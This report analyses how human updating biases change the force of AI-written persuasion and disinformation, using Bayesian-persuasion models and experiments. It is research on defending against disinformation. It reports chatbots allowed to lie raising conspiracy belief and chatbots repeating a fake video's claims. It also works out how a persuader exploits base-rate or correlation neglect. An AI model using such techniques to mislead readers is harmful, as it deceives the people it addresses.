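# AI-written persuasion and audiences that do not update like Bayesians: what updating biases imply for generated disinformation

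## What the question means and the terms it needs

Bayes' rule is the standard account, in statistics and economics, of how people should revise their beliefs in light of new evidence. People depart from it in systematic ways, known as updating biases. Psychologists have studied these biases since the 1960s, and economists have more recently worked out how they affect a persuader who chooses strategically what information to provide. Sometimes the persuader does worse than he would against an audience that followed Bayes' rule. This seems to imply that updating biases partly protect real readers from AI-written persuasion, including disinformation.

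The European Commission, in *online disinformation*, defines disinformation as false or misleading content spread to deceive or to gain money or political advantage, and misinformation as such content spread without harmful intent. In this report, generated disinformation is false or misleading content that an AI system writes and that someone spreads to deceive. It already circulates. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write news stories under their names (Ahmed 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). The operatives had tried to place almost 100 of these fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, and legitimate outlets published some of them.

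The claim is plainly right at one extreme, since no message can persuade a person who never changes her mind. In this literature, the sender chooses what information to provide, and the receiver updates on it and acts. De Clippel and Zhang (2020) point out in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* that a receiver who never updates is the worst a sender can face. Milder biases may protect people too. Bervoets, Faure and Renou cite work on sender-receiver games in which a receiver who departs from Bayes' rule gets more information out of the sender than a Bayesian would.

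At the other extreme, a totally gullible receiver adopts whatever belief a message suggests. She is as far from Bayes' rule as the stubborn one, but she is the best a sender could hope for. Between these extremes, de Clippel and Zhang proved that, for a broad class of updating rules that includes Bayes' rule, no rule makes receivers easier to persuade than another in every situation. The claim therefore cannot hold for biased audiences in general. It might still hold for a given audience with a known bias, but we need some terms to say when.

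### Updating in odds

Suppose that a week before a local election, a story spreads that a candidate for mayor once hid a fraud conviction. About one in five allegations made this late in a campaign turns out to be true (the figures here are invented). That frequency is the base rate. A reader's prior is the probability she gives the claim before she sees the message. If she knows the base rate and nothing else relevant, her prior should be 20%, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25).

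She now reads an article that quotes from a court file. What counts, under Bayes' rule, is how much more often an article like this appears when the allegation is true than when it is false. Say that 60% of true allegations produce one and 20% of false allegations do. The likelihood ratio is then 60/20, or 3, and the rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

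Three times 0.25 gives odds of 0.75. Dividing odds by one plus themselves turns them back into a probability, here 0.75/1.75, or about 43%. This is her posterior, the belief she holds after the message. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 such allegations, 20 are true, and 12 of those produce an article; 80 are false, and 16 of those produce one. So 12 of the 28 articles are accurate, or about 43%. The article has more than doubled her belief in the charge, but she still thinks, correctly, that it is more likely false than true.

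The likelihood ratio of 3 in this calculation depends on how articles come about, not on how convincing they feel. If AI systems make it easy to produce a plausible article about a court file that does not exist, false allegations will lead to such articles about as often as true ones. The ratio will then fall towards 1, and a Bayesian who knows this will barely change her belief. A reader who still uses 3 is applying Bayes' rule correctly to an outdated number. Whether she counts as a Bayesian is partly a matter of definition. Little (2023), in an overview of formal models of persuasion, reserves the word for a target who also understands the speaker's strategy, which she does not. The difference between a wrong input and a wrong rule still matters because the remedies differ. A reader with a wrong input needs better information about where articles come from, while a reader with a wrong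 rule needs help with the inference. The two can be hard for an observer to tell apart. De Clippel and Zhang show that a Bayesian whose prior differs from the sender's is mathematically equivalent to a non-Bayesian who shares the sender's prior.

The usual way to write down a wrong rule is a formula that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980. It puts an exponent on each of the two terms:

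posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^β × (prior odds)^α

With α and β both at 1, this is Bayes' rule. An α below 1 is base-rate neglect, which gives the prior odds too little weight. At α = 0.5 and β = 1, the reader's prior odds of 0.25 count as 0.5, and she ends at odds of 1.5, or 60%, so she now thinks the candidate probably did it. (Had she started out thinking the charge likely, the same α would have pulled her belief down towards even odds.) A β below 1 is underinference, which gives the new evidence too little weight. At β = 0.5 and α = 1, the likelihood ratio of 3 counts as about 1.7, and she ends at 30%. A reader with both biases, α = β = 0.5, ends at 46%, within four points of the Bayesian answer. Knowing that an audience neglects base rates is therefore not enough to predict even the direction of its error.

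Conservatism is an older idea, from the psychologist Ward Edwards. A conservative reader's final belief is a weighted average of her prior (weight χ) and the correct Bayesian belief (weight 1 − χ). With χ = 0.5, she finishes halfway between 20% and 43%, at about 31%. Underinference gave almost the same result, though the formulas differ. Shavit (2026) points out in *Two base rates, two weights* that seeing someone move too little from her prior does not settle whether she overweights the prior or underweights the evidence. Shavit also notes a long-running dispute over how universal base-rate neglect is, so we should not assume that a particular audience has any of these biases.

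Correlation neglect means treating messages that share an origin as if each were independent evidence. Suppose three websites reprint the article about the court file. A Bayesian who knows they are reprints stays at 43%. A reader who takes them for three separate discoveries multiplies the odds by 3 three times, reaches odds of 6.75, and is 87% sure. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found experimentally that many people double-count like this. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, proved that a sender with unlimited signals can fully manipulate a receiver who double-counts.

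During the 2026 US midterms, a fake video with links to Russia accused James Talarico, a Senate nominee in Texas, of misconduct. AI tools from Google and Microsoft then repeated false claims from the video, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A voter who saw the video and checked it with one of those tools could have mistaken the repeated claim for independent confirmation, even though both came from the same source. Under the Commission's definitions, the video was disinformation and the chatbot's answer was misinformation, because nobody at either company meant to deceive, but that difference in intent doesn't change how the voter updates.

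### What it would mean for AI persuasion to lose force

The phrase "loses force" needs a comparison, and three different ones are in play.

An AI-written message might have less effect on a biased audience than it would have on a Bayesian one. In the mayoral example, the article moves a Bayesian by 23 percentage points and a reader with β = 0.5 by only 10, less than half as much. The economists' theorems concern this comparison. It is hard to test because experimenters cannot recruit perfect Bayesians and have to calculate what they would have believed.

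Researchers can test directly whether AI-written text has less effect than human-written text on the same audience. They measure the persuasion effect of each, which is the average change in belief or attitude that a message causes compared with a control group. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, did this with live text conversations on British policy questions and found that AI systems shifted attitudes 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did.

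A bias that dampens the effect of all evidence will not reverse such a ranking. If the AI-written article has its likelihood ratio of 3 and a human-written rival has a ratio of 2, Bayesian readers end at 43% and 33%, while readers with β = 0.5 end at 30% and 26%. The AI system's lead shrinks from ten points to four but does not disappear. To change which author persuades more, a bias would have to act on something that one kind of author supplies more of than the other. Volume is the obvious candidate, because correlation neglect favours whoever can publish the most.

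Finally, the effect might be too weak to matter. That depends on how people act on their beliefs and how many people a campaign affects. Suppose a voter will abandon the candidate once she thinks the fraud charge is more likely true than false. A Bayesian at 43% stays, as does an underinferring reader at 30%, so underinference halves the change in belief without changing the vote. A reader with base-rate neglect, at 60%, leaves. "Reach" can mean the number of people a campaign exposes or the number of those people it changes, and the two are easy to confuse. A campaign that exposes a million people and changes the votes of one in 200 changes 5,000 votes, which can decide a close race but would go unnoticed in a landslide.

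These comparisons can give opposite answers about the same message. An audience may respond far less than Bayesians would, yet respond more to a machine than to any human advocate and include enough people near a threshold to swing a decision. We therefore learn very little about the danger of generated disinformation just from knowing that biased readers underreact.

### Choosing evidence and writing text

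Most of the economic results build on the model in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). Its leading example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both start with a 30% probability that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses an investigation (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run) and must by law report its full outcome. His best choice is an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the judge convicts because the model assumes she breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour. She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

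This is Bayesian persuasion in the technical sense, meaning that the sender commits in advance to a known rule for producing evidence. The prosecutor gains only by choosing what to investigate. He cannot falsify or hide the result, and his eloquence plays no part. De Clippel and Zhang keep this set-up and change only how the receiver updates. Under the main class of updating rules they study, the only feature of a result that affects her belief is how probable it is in each state of the world, so a dull report and a gripping report of the same court file count as the same signal.

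Unlike the prosecutor in the model, who must report honestly, an AI system that writes disinformation can lie, and the reader seldom knows what instructions it was given. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants' belief in conspiracy theories rose substantially after chatbots were told to argue for those theories and allowed to lie.

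Wording matters as well, but economists have to add it to their models separately. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) treats framing as a message that carries no information about the particular case but shifts the receiver's prior, possibly in a non-Bayesian way, before any evidence arrives. In the paper's main example, a clothing brand's slogan is the framing, and its discounts, which vary by product, are the evidence. Text can also change how readers interpret facts they already have. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies persuaders who offer an explanation of known data but no new data, which is close to what a good deal of political writing does.

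For the shielding claim, this means that a weak response to evidence may protect a reader less than the formula suggests. Underinference is an exponent on the likelihood ratio. If a text works by shifting the prior, the exponent does not apply to that shift, and a reader who responds weakly to evidence may still respond strongly to framing. Some of the economics probably carries over, though. Hackenburg and colleagues traced the AI systems' advantage largely to how quickly they supplied large quantities of information, and choosing which facts to show someone at least resembles the prosecutor's choice. How much carries over needs checking case by case before anyone applies a theorem about signals to a chatbot or a fake news story.

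Judging the claim takes five steps. The first is to find out which updating bias the audience has and how strong it is. The second is to calculate how that bias changes the effect of one message, and then of many messages from senders who repeat themselves and adapt. The third is to check whether the calculation's assumptions fit AI-written text. The fourth is to compare the result with experiments on people, including any that measure the bias and the persuasion effect together. The last is to estimate reach, in both senses of the word.

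## How to find out which updating biases an audience has

Nobody can observe α and β directly. Researchers set people a problem with a known right answer, ask them for a probability, and work back from what they say to the weights that would have produced it. The arithmetic is easiest with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition and exponents into ordinary multipliers. Grether's model then becomes:

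log(posterior odds) = β × log(likelihood ratio) + α × log(prior odds)

A researcher can isolate each weight by choosing a problem that makes the other term zero, which happens when the ratio inside its logarithm is 1. If the claim is initially as likely to be true as false, the prior odds are 1, the last term disappears, and any error in the answer must come from β. If the evidence is worthless, its likelihood ratio is 1, and any error must come from α.

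### From answers to weights

Suppose an experimenter tells people that a claim has an even chance of being true and then shows them evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. Bayes' rule gives odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. If people answer 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1, their β is log 4 divided by log 9, or about 0.63.

The same people now get a claim with a base rate of 10%, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. The evidence is as strong as before and exactly cancels the base rate, so the right answer is 50%. They say 75%, or odds of 3. We know from the first problem that they treat this evidence as multiplying the odds by 4. The base rate must therefore have lowered their odds only from 4 to 3, when it should have divided them by 9. Their α is log 0.75 divided by log (1/9), or about 0.13.

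Both problems are necessary. If an experimenter ran only the second and assumed that people weigh evidence correctly, they would estimate α at 0.5. If they assumed that people use base rates correctly, they would estimate β at 1.5 and report that these participants overreact to evidence, although they underreact to it. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) warns against this mistake and points out that it reverses when the base rate and the evidence agree. If our imaginary participants were given a base rate of 90% and the same favourable evidence, they would end at 84%. They would become less confident after seeing support for the claim, because neglecting the base rate would lower their estimate more than the evidence would raise it.

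Real people can become less confident in a hypothesis after seeing evidence that supports it. The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky told participants that a hypothesis had a 90% chance of being true, then showed them ten signals, six of which supported it. The median answer was 70%, when the right answer was about 95%.

Researchers fit the equation as a regression on answers to many such problems, and the slopes on the two logarithms estimate β and α. This works well when the evidence is a handful of coloured balls, because researchers can calculate the likelihood ratio. It is harder when the evidence is a message in words, because nobody knows its likelihood ratio.

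Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found a partial way around this problem in 1973. They gave two groups the same short description of a man called Jack, who liked carpentry and mathematical puzzles, and asked how likely he was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. They told one group that the description came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told the other that the pool had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. The description was equally strong evidence for both groups, so its strength cancels out when their odds are compared. By Bayes' rule, the second group's odds should have been 5.4 times the first group's. Averaged over Jack and four similar descriptions, the groups answered 50% and 55%, so the odds differed by a factor of only 1.2, which implies an α of about 0.12.

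A researcher could do the same with an AI-written article by showing it to two groups and telling each group a different base rate. This would give α but not β, since estimating β also requires a likelihood ratio for the article.

Kahneman and Tversky also tried a description meant to contain no useful information. The median answer was 50% in both groups, regardless of the base rate. People who got no description repeated the base rate. People seem to neglect a base rate only when they have something to update on, even if it is uninformative. Some later experiments with uninformative descriptions repeated this result, but others found that people kept to the base rate.

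### What the urn experiments found

Most of the evidence on β comes from a simpler task that Ward Edwards and his students made popular in the 1960s. One urn holds 70% red and 30% blue poker chips, and another holds 30% red and 70% blue. Someone picks an urn at random and draws twelve chips, eight red and four blue. People then estimate the probability that the chips came from the mostly red urn. Edwards reported that most people say 70% or 80%, but the right answer is 97%. Since the urns were equally likely to begin with, the whole error comes from β, which works out to between 0.25 and 0.41.

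Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, reviewed several decades of such experiments and pooled the results of those that reported enough data. (Benjamin writes c for β and d for α.) The estimates depend on whether participants saw all the evidence at once or updated after each piece:

| How participants saw the evidence | β (weight on evidence) | α (weight on prior) |
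|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| All at once, paid for accuracy | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| One piece at a time | 0.53 | 0.88 |

All six numbers are below 1, so the average participant gave too little weight to both the evidence and the prior. Paying participants for accuracy raised β but did not bring it near 1, and α was even lower in the paid experiments. Estimates of β varied widely, from 0.25 to 1.23 among eight papers that presented evidence piece by piece.

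Much of the difference between the rows probably comes from how much evidence people received at once. Kahneman and Tversky asked people how likely it was that a sample came from a deck with two-thirds of its cards marked *a* rather than a deck with one-third. For samples of 4 *a*'s out of 6, 8 out of 12 and 40 out of 60, the correct answers are 80%, 94% and practically 100%, but the median answers were 68%, 70% and 70%. People had judged by the proportion of *a*'s and ignored the sample size. This result was extreme, but every study that varied the sample size found worse underinference with larger samples. For a single signal, Benjamin's average β is 0.70, or 0.86 when the experimenters paid for accuracy.

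So the right estimate for an audience depends on how its evidence arrives. Someone who sees one post a day is closer to the bottom row of the table, while a reader of a dossier of thirty findings is closer to the top. Applying 0.20 to the first person would badly understate how far a single post could move her.

People can both neglect base rates and underreact to evidence. Grether's model gives the prior and the evidence separate weights, and in Benjamin's averages both weights are lower than Bayes' rule requires, although researchers sometimes talk as if too much weight on one meant too little on the other. Which bias shows up depends on the problem. The classic urn task starts from even odds, so there is no base rate to neglect and an experimenter can see only underinference. The classic base-rate problem pits evidence against a lopsided base rate, so neglecting the base rate looks like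 jumping to conclusions.

The best-known problem of that kind concerns a hit-and-run accident in a city where 15% of the cabs are Green and the rest are Blue. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says the cab was Green. The probability that it was Green is 41%. When the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel gave the problem to high school graduates, 36% of them answered 80%, the figure you get by ignoring the base rate completely, and only about a tenth came close to 41%. Benjamin cites a study that also found widespread base-rate neglect in a representative sample of 988 Germans.

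### Weak evidence and surprising evidence

Benjamin concluded that "underinference is by far the dominant direction of bias", but hardly any of the experiments behind that conclusion used weak evidence. The conclusion would be good news for anyone worried about disinformation if it held for weak evidence too.

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) told 500 people that a computer had picked one of two decks of cards, each equally likely, and showed them a card whose suit was more common in one deck than in the other. The experiment covered 16 strengths of evidence. People updated too little when the card should have raised their confidence in one deck to 67% or more, and too much when it should have raised it to less than 60%. They treated the weakest cards as about twice as informative as they were. The switch from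 updating too much to updating too little came at about 64%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

Augenblick and colleagues explain this by supposing that people perceive the strength of evidence imprecisely, so they treat all evidence as closer to moderate strength than it is. They summarise this imprecision with an exponent of 0.76. They also call it β, but unlike Grether's β, it describes how perceived strength grows with true strength, so the Grether weight it implies changes with the strength of the evidence. By their estimates, that weight is about 0.73 for a likelihood ratio of 9 and about 1.5 for a likelihood ratio of 1.1.

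This is a problem for the idea that underinference protects readers. When articles are easy to fabricate, an article's likelihood ratio moves towards 1, as in the mayoral example, where people overinfer. The error from one message is small, but it favours the persuader. On the same estimates, a reader who should move from 50% to 52.4% moves to 53.7%. Unlike the card players, newspaper readers also don't know exactly how strong their evidence is, so their sense of its strength is probably less precise, if anything.

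Guessing at cards for a small bonus is very different from real life, so Augenblick and colleagues also looked at betting and financial markets. Nobody knows the strength of each piece of news in those markets, so they used a test that doesn't require it. A Bayesian's beliefs should move, on average, exactly as much as her uncertainty falls, if movement is measured by squared changes in belief and uncertainty by p(1 − p), where p is the probability she assigns. Someone who starts at 50% has an uncertainty of 0.25. By the time she learns the truth, her squared movements should add up to 0.25 on average, whatever evidence she saw along the way. Suppose she sees one piece of evidence that is right nine times in ten before she learns the truth. If she underreacts and answers 80% instead of 90%, the total averages 0.19. If she overreacts and answers 95%, it averages about 0.30.

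Prices of bets on more than 20,000 sporting events, and of options on the S&P 500 share index, moved too much when the outcome was far off and the news was weak, and too little near the end, when the news was strong. A pollster could apply the same test to voters' beliefs about an election result. The test would not work for claims whose truth is never established, which include a good deal of disinformation.

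The number of possible answers also matters. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, ran the standard task with bags of coloured balls and found the usual underreaction when there were two bags. With three bags, most participants overreacted, and the overreaction grew steadily as the number of bags increased to 11. They argue that people faced with many possibilities focus on the one the evidence most strongly suggests and give it too much weight. Underreaction measured with two bags may therefore not carry over from a yes-or-no question, such as whether a mayor hid a conviction, to one with many possible answers, such as how dangerous a vaccine is.

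Ba and colleagues also found that when one of the two bags was more likely from the start, people overreacted to surprising evidence and underreacted to evidence they expected. Base-rate neglect alone would produce that pattern.

In all these experiments, people had good reason to trust the evidence because the experimenter had told them how it was produced. Readers of a news story have no such assurance. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) proves that someone who gives some weight to the possibility that her evidence is uninformative will underreact to surprises in every experiment. A low β in a study that used real articles might therefore reflect distrust rather than an error of inference. Such distrust can be sensible when many articles are fake, and it could disappear once the same text appeared under a name the reader trusted.

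### Feedback, and differences between people

Base-rate neglect can persist even after people repeatedly see the correct outcome. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) gave participants a problem with the same numbers as the cab problem: a base rate of 15%, a signal that is right 80% of the time, and a correct answer of 41%. Participants answered it 200 times, learning the truth after each round, with a record of all past rounds on the screen. Their average answer after a positive signal fell only from 64% to 54%, so on average they still thought the less likely possibility was the more likely one.

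A second group had only the feedback and never learned the base rate or the accuracy of the signal. They ended at 46%, closer to the truth than the people who had enough information to calculate it. Esponda and colleagues attribute the difference to misplaced confidence, because people who had the statistics thought they had already solved the problem. When participants could fix their answer and stop looking at feedback, half of those with the statistics had done so within 20 rounds, compared with 6% of those without. A single message after the first round telling people that their answer was wrong brought the final average down to 43%.

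Readers of political news are in a worse position than any of these groups because they seldom find out whether a story was true, and almost never in a form that would let them tally the results. Experience alone is unlikely to correct their biases.

Outside the laboratory, Bhuller and Sigstad (2025), in *Feedback and Learning*, studied Norwegian trial judges whose sentences went to randomly assigned appeal panels, some more inclined to reverse than others. Judges whose sentence was reversed changed how readily they imposed prison in later cases. A reversal explicitly notifies the judge of an error, so it is more like the single message that worked for Esponda and colleagues than like their record of past rounds, which came without comment. Augenblick and colleagues cite an early version of the study as a case of overreaction to information that may have been weak. But the study measures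 how judges respond to correction, so it can't be used to estimate α or β.

Averages can also hide opposite mistakes. Llorente-Saguer, Oliveros and Zultan (2023), in *Value of Superficial Information Characteristics*, estimated the two weights for each of 190 participants, who fell into two groups of roughly equal size. When the source of evidence was equally accurate in both directions, one group took the evidence at about its true value, with a weight of 1.06, and nearly ignored the base rate, giving the prior a weight of 0.14. The other group mostly neglected the new information, giving it a weight of 0.55 and the prior 0.83.

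For the earlier claim with a 10% base rate and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, the right answer is 50%. The weights for the whole sample (0.79 and 0.52) imply an answer of 64%, which looks like a mild overreaction shared by most people. But the weights for the two groups imply answers of 88% and 35%, so hardly anyone in such an audience would resemble the average. A campaign that needed people to pass 50% would easily persuade about half of them and fail to get the rest past that threshold.

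The two groups also behaved differently in a separate task with money at stake. Members of the first group followed the evidence even when the base rate made that a bad bet, as if following it were worth an extra 28 percentage points in the chance of winning. In the second group the figure was about 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

An average β of 0.5 can arise because everyone moved half as far as they should, or because half of them did not move and the rest moved the full distance. A study that reports only the average does not let us distinguish these cases. Benjamin cites several studies in which a third to a half of participants did not change their answer after a signal.

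### Do natural frequencies make the bias disappear?

Some psychologists object that base-rate neglect comes largely from how experimenters phrase their questions. Drawing on evolutionary psychology, they argue that human reasoning developed to handle counts of cases rather than percentages, and that people do much better when a problem is stated in counts. In the mayoral example, a 20% base rate and a likelihood ratio of 3 are hard to combine in one's head, but the answer is easy to see from a count of 12 accurate articles out of 28.

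There is a good deal of truth in the objection. Esponda and colleagues found that people who learned only from seeing cases got close to the right answer, which they note fits the theory. Participants without a running table of how often each signal had been right ended at 41%, exactly the Bayesian answer, and those with the table ended at 44%.

Frequency formats weaken base-rate neglect but do not eliminate it, according to a review by Aron Barbey and Steven Sloman that Benjamin cites. People also neglect base rates in urn experiments, where they can see the random process. More importantly for disinformation, people rarely get information in a frequency format. A fabricated news story does not come with a count of how many similar stories were false, and whoever wrote it has good reason to leave one out.

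Some readers will have built up their own rough count of how past allegations turned out. A fact-checker who has followed a hundred late-campaign allegations to their outcomes may judge the next one well without knowing any formula. The natural-frequency research gives us reason to expect small biases in people like her, but much less reason to expect them in readers who see the allegations and never learn the outcomes. It also suggests that publishing such counts would be a useful and inexpensive correction.

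### Beliefs that people bring with them

The main error is applying a weight from an urn experiment, or from a problem with printed statistics, to what people already believe about a vaccine or a politician.

Even among laboratory problems, the weights shift with the content. Base-rate neglect in the cab problem fell sharply when Kahneman and Tversky told people that 85% of the city's cab *accidents* involved Blue cabs, which made the base rate seem relevant to how the drivers behave. Bar-Hillel almost eliminated it by making the evidence as general as the base rate. In her version, the witness heard an intercom instead of seeing the cab, and most Green cabs had intercoms while most Blue cabs did not. Kopp (2025) observes that researchers have traditionally studied conservatism with abstract urns, where the set-up may make the prior hard to overlook, and have often studied base-rate neglect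 with realistic stories. The apparent difference between the two biases may partly be due to the different tasks used to study them.

A belief that someone has held for years is even less like a prior probability printed on an instruction sheet. Participants in an urn experiment have no stake in which urn was chosen, and Benjamin's review of updating concentrates on settings where people want only to be accurate. People often want a political claim to be true or false, which can change how they treat both the evidence and their prior.

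Judging by Benjamin's averages, people may treat their own beliefs differently from statistics they are given. When evidence arrives piece by piece, the prior at each step after the first is the participant's own previous answer, and the average α is 0.88. In the one-shot experiments, the experimenter supplies the prior, and α is 0.60 or lower. The two sets of experiments differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. But it fits with confirmation bias, the tendency to misread new evidence as support for what one already thinks, which Benjamin and colleagues discuss as counteracting base-rate neglect. People could easily give too much weight to a prior that is a firmly held political belief.

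The value chosen for α can greatly change the predicted belief. Suppose a reader gives a health rumour a 5% chance of being true, then sees an article with a likelihood ratio of 3, which she weighs correctly. She ends at 14% if her α is 1, but at 46% if it is 0.43, the figure from the paid urn experiments. An analyst who borrowed the 0.43 figure would predict that she is close to believing the rumour, when she may have become only slightly less sceptical.

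To estimate the weights for a real audience, a researcher has to ask its members how likely they thought the claim was before they saw the message, how often they would expect such a message if the claim were true and if it were false, and how likely they think the claim is now. The answers will be less precise than the probabilities in an urn experiment, and people may adjust them to look consistent, but they would at least concern the beliefs that a campaign is trying to change.

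## How to calculate what a bias does to a single message

Estimates of α and β describe how an audience handles evidence. Their effect on persuasion also depends on how the persuader responds to them, because a persuader who knows his audience will choose different evidence for a stubborn reader than for a credulous one. We start with Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a prosecutor and a judge, because the prosecutor's problem reduces to choosing one number.

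### The prosecutor's best investigation

Thirty of every 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without evidence, she acquits everyone. If an investigation always uncovered the truth, she would convict the 30 who are guilty.

The prosecutor can get more than 30 convictions if the investigation also incriminates some innocent defendants. It should incriminate every guilty defendant, since each one adds a conviction and makes an incriminating report more credible. He then chooses x, the share of innocent defendants it incriminates. An incriminating report has a likelihood ratio of 1/x, so the judge's posterior odds of guilt are 1/x times 3/7. She convicts if those odds are at least 1, so x can be as high as 3/7. At that value, the investigation incriminates 30 of the 70 innocent defendants, for a total of 60 convictions.

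At this point the judge is barely willing to convict. If she were any surer of guilt, the prosecutor could incriminate a few more innocent people and she would still convict. When she acquits, she is certain the defendant is innocent, because the investigation clears only innocent people. Clearing a guilty person would lose the prosecutor a conviction.

The judge's average belief never changes. She ends at 0% in 40 cases and at 50% in 60, which averages to 30%, her starting belief. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule puts no other restriction on the prosecutor, who can produce any spread of beliefs that averages to the prior. A researcher who measured the average change in the judge's belief, counting the reports that cleared people as well as those that incriminated them, would therefore find a persuasion effect of zero, even though convictions had risen from none to 60.

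Sixty is also a ceiling. A prosecutor who could conceal his results, or who could only make assertions, would do no better against a Bayesian judge who understood his strategy. (Whether the readers of disinformation are in that judge's position is a separate question.)

### Finding the best result for a biased receiver

A graph gives the same answer and is easier to adapt to biased receivers. The horizontal axis shows the judge's belief in guilt, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis shows the prosecutor's payoff, which is 0 while her belief is below 0.5 and 1 from there on. A string stretched tightly over the top of this graph rises in a straight line from the bottom left corner to the top of the step at 0.5, then runs flat. At the prior of 0.3, the string's height is 0.6, which is the prosecutor's best conviction rate. He should produce the beliefs 0 and 0.5, the nearest points on either side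 of the prior where the string touches the graph.

Economists call this method concavification. It works because every point on a straight stretch of the string is a weighted average of the outcomes at its two ends, and the same weights make the beliefs at those ends average out to the prior.

De Clippel and Zhang extended the method to receivers whose belief is a fixed distortion of the Bayesian one, meaning that her prior and the Bayesian belief determine what she will conclude, whatever the evidence was. The horizontal axis now shows the Bayesian belief, and the vertical axis shows what the sender gets when the receiver acts on her distorted one. For the judge, this only moves the step. With β = 0.5 (and α = 1), she reaches 50% when a Bayesian would reach 70%, so the string now runs to the edge of a step at 0.7. At her prior of 0.3, the string's height is 0.3/0.7, or 43%.

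In problems with two possible states and a yes-or-no decision, the sender's highest chance of persuading the receiver is therefore the prior divided by the correct belief at which she changes her mind. If she changes it without any real evidence, that chance is 100%.

To qualify, an updating rule must make the receiver's belief depend only on the relative probabilities of the evidence in each state. A report that appears for 60% of guilty and 20% of innocent defendants must therefore affect her exactly as one that appears for 6% and 2%. Grether's model and conservatism both qualify. So do some forms of motivated reasoning, in which the receiver trades accuracy against staying close to a belief she likes. Correlation neglect does not qualify, because the receiver's belief also depends on how many pieces the sender splits the evidence into.

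### The formula for Grether's model

For a judge with weights α and β, an incriminating report produces posterior odds of (1/x)^β × (prior odds)^α. Setting these equal to the odds at which she convicts, the threshold odds, and solving for x gives the largest share of innocent defendants that the prosecutor can incriminate:

x = [(prior odds)^α ÷ (threshold odds)]^(1/β)

If this is above 1, x is 1. If a proportion p of defendants are guilty, the conviction rate is p + (1 − p)x.

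The formula is different for a conservative judge, because her belief is an average of probabilities rather than a product of odds. If her threshold probability is t, she convicts once the correct belief reaches (t − χp) ÷ (1 − χ), and the conviction rate is p divided by that number. At χ = 0.5, she too needs the correct belief to reach 70%.

| Judge (30% guilty, convicts at 50%) | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted |
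|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 60 | 30 |
| Base-rate neglect (α = 0.5) | 76 | 46 |
| Underinference (β = 0.5) | 43 | 13 |
| Both (α = β = 0.5) | 60 | 30 |
| Conservatism (χ = 0.5) | 43 | 13 |

The last column is probably more useful to anyone worried about disinformation, because it shows how many false claims the judge acts on. Base-rate neglect raises that number by about half, and underinference cuts it by more than half.

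The two biases cancel exactly in the fourth row. When the threshold is 50%, the threshold odds are 1 and drop out of the formula, so x depends only on the ratio of α to β. An audience can therefore depart far from Bayes' rule in both respects and still be exactly as easy to persuade as a Bayesian one. The averages in Benjamin's review don't cancel exactly. They imply 36 convictions for people who see all the evidence at once, 57 if the experimenter also pays them for accuracy, and 47 for people who see it piece by piece. All three are below 60, which gives some support to the idea that ordinary updating biases weaken persuasion. But the range is wide and comes from differences in how experimenters ran the task.

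Underinference and conservatism give the same answer here, but they differ when the bias is severe. Conclusive proof still convinces an underinferring judge however small β gets, so the prosecutor can always convict the 30 guilty defendants, but he loses the ability to convict innocent ones. A conservative judge with χ above about 0.71 can't reach 50% even when the proof is conclusive, so he convicts nobody. Just below that point, the prosecutor could still win slightly more than 30 convictions if his evidence was nearly perfect.

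The two biases also differ in their effect on the average belief. A conservative receiver's beliefs still average out to her prior, as a Bayesian's do, and *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), which models such a receiver, relies on this. The conservative judge ends at 50% after an incriminating report and at 15% after a clearing one, and the average is still 30%. Under underinference the average falls to 21%, because she fully accepts the clearing reports, which are conclusive, but the incriminating ones raise her belief only to 50%.

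People can also overreact to evidence. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2025) uses the same courtroom example, but with a judge who moves one and a half times as far from her prior as a Bayesian would. The prosecutor can then convict 69 of 100 defendants.

A constant β is a simplification. The card experiments of Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people underinfer from strong evidence and overinfer from weak evidence, so β should match the strength of the evidence the sender has to supply. A Bayesian judge who starts at 30% needs a likelihood ratio of 2.3, which is strong enough for people to underinfer. If we carry over their estimates, which come from problems with even starting odds, the prosecutor convicts about 57 defendants instead of 60. A judge who starts at 45% needs a ratio of only 1.2, which is weak enough for people to overinfer, and the prosecutor convicts about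 93 instead of 90. Underinference may therefore give the least protection to people who are already close to being persuaded.

### When the sender does not adjust

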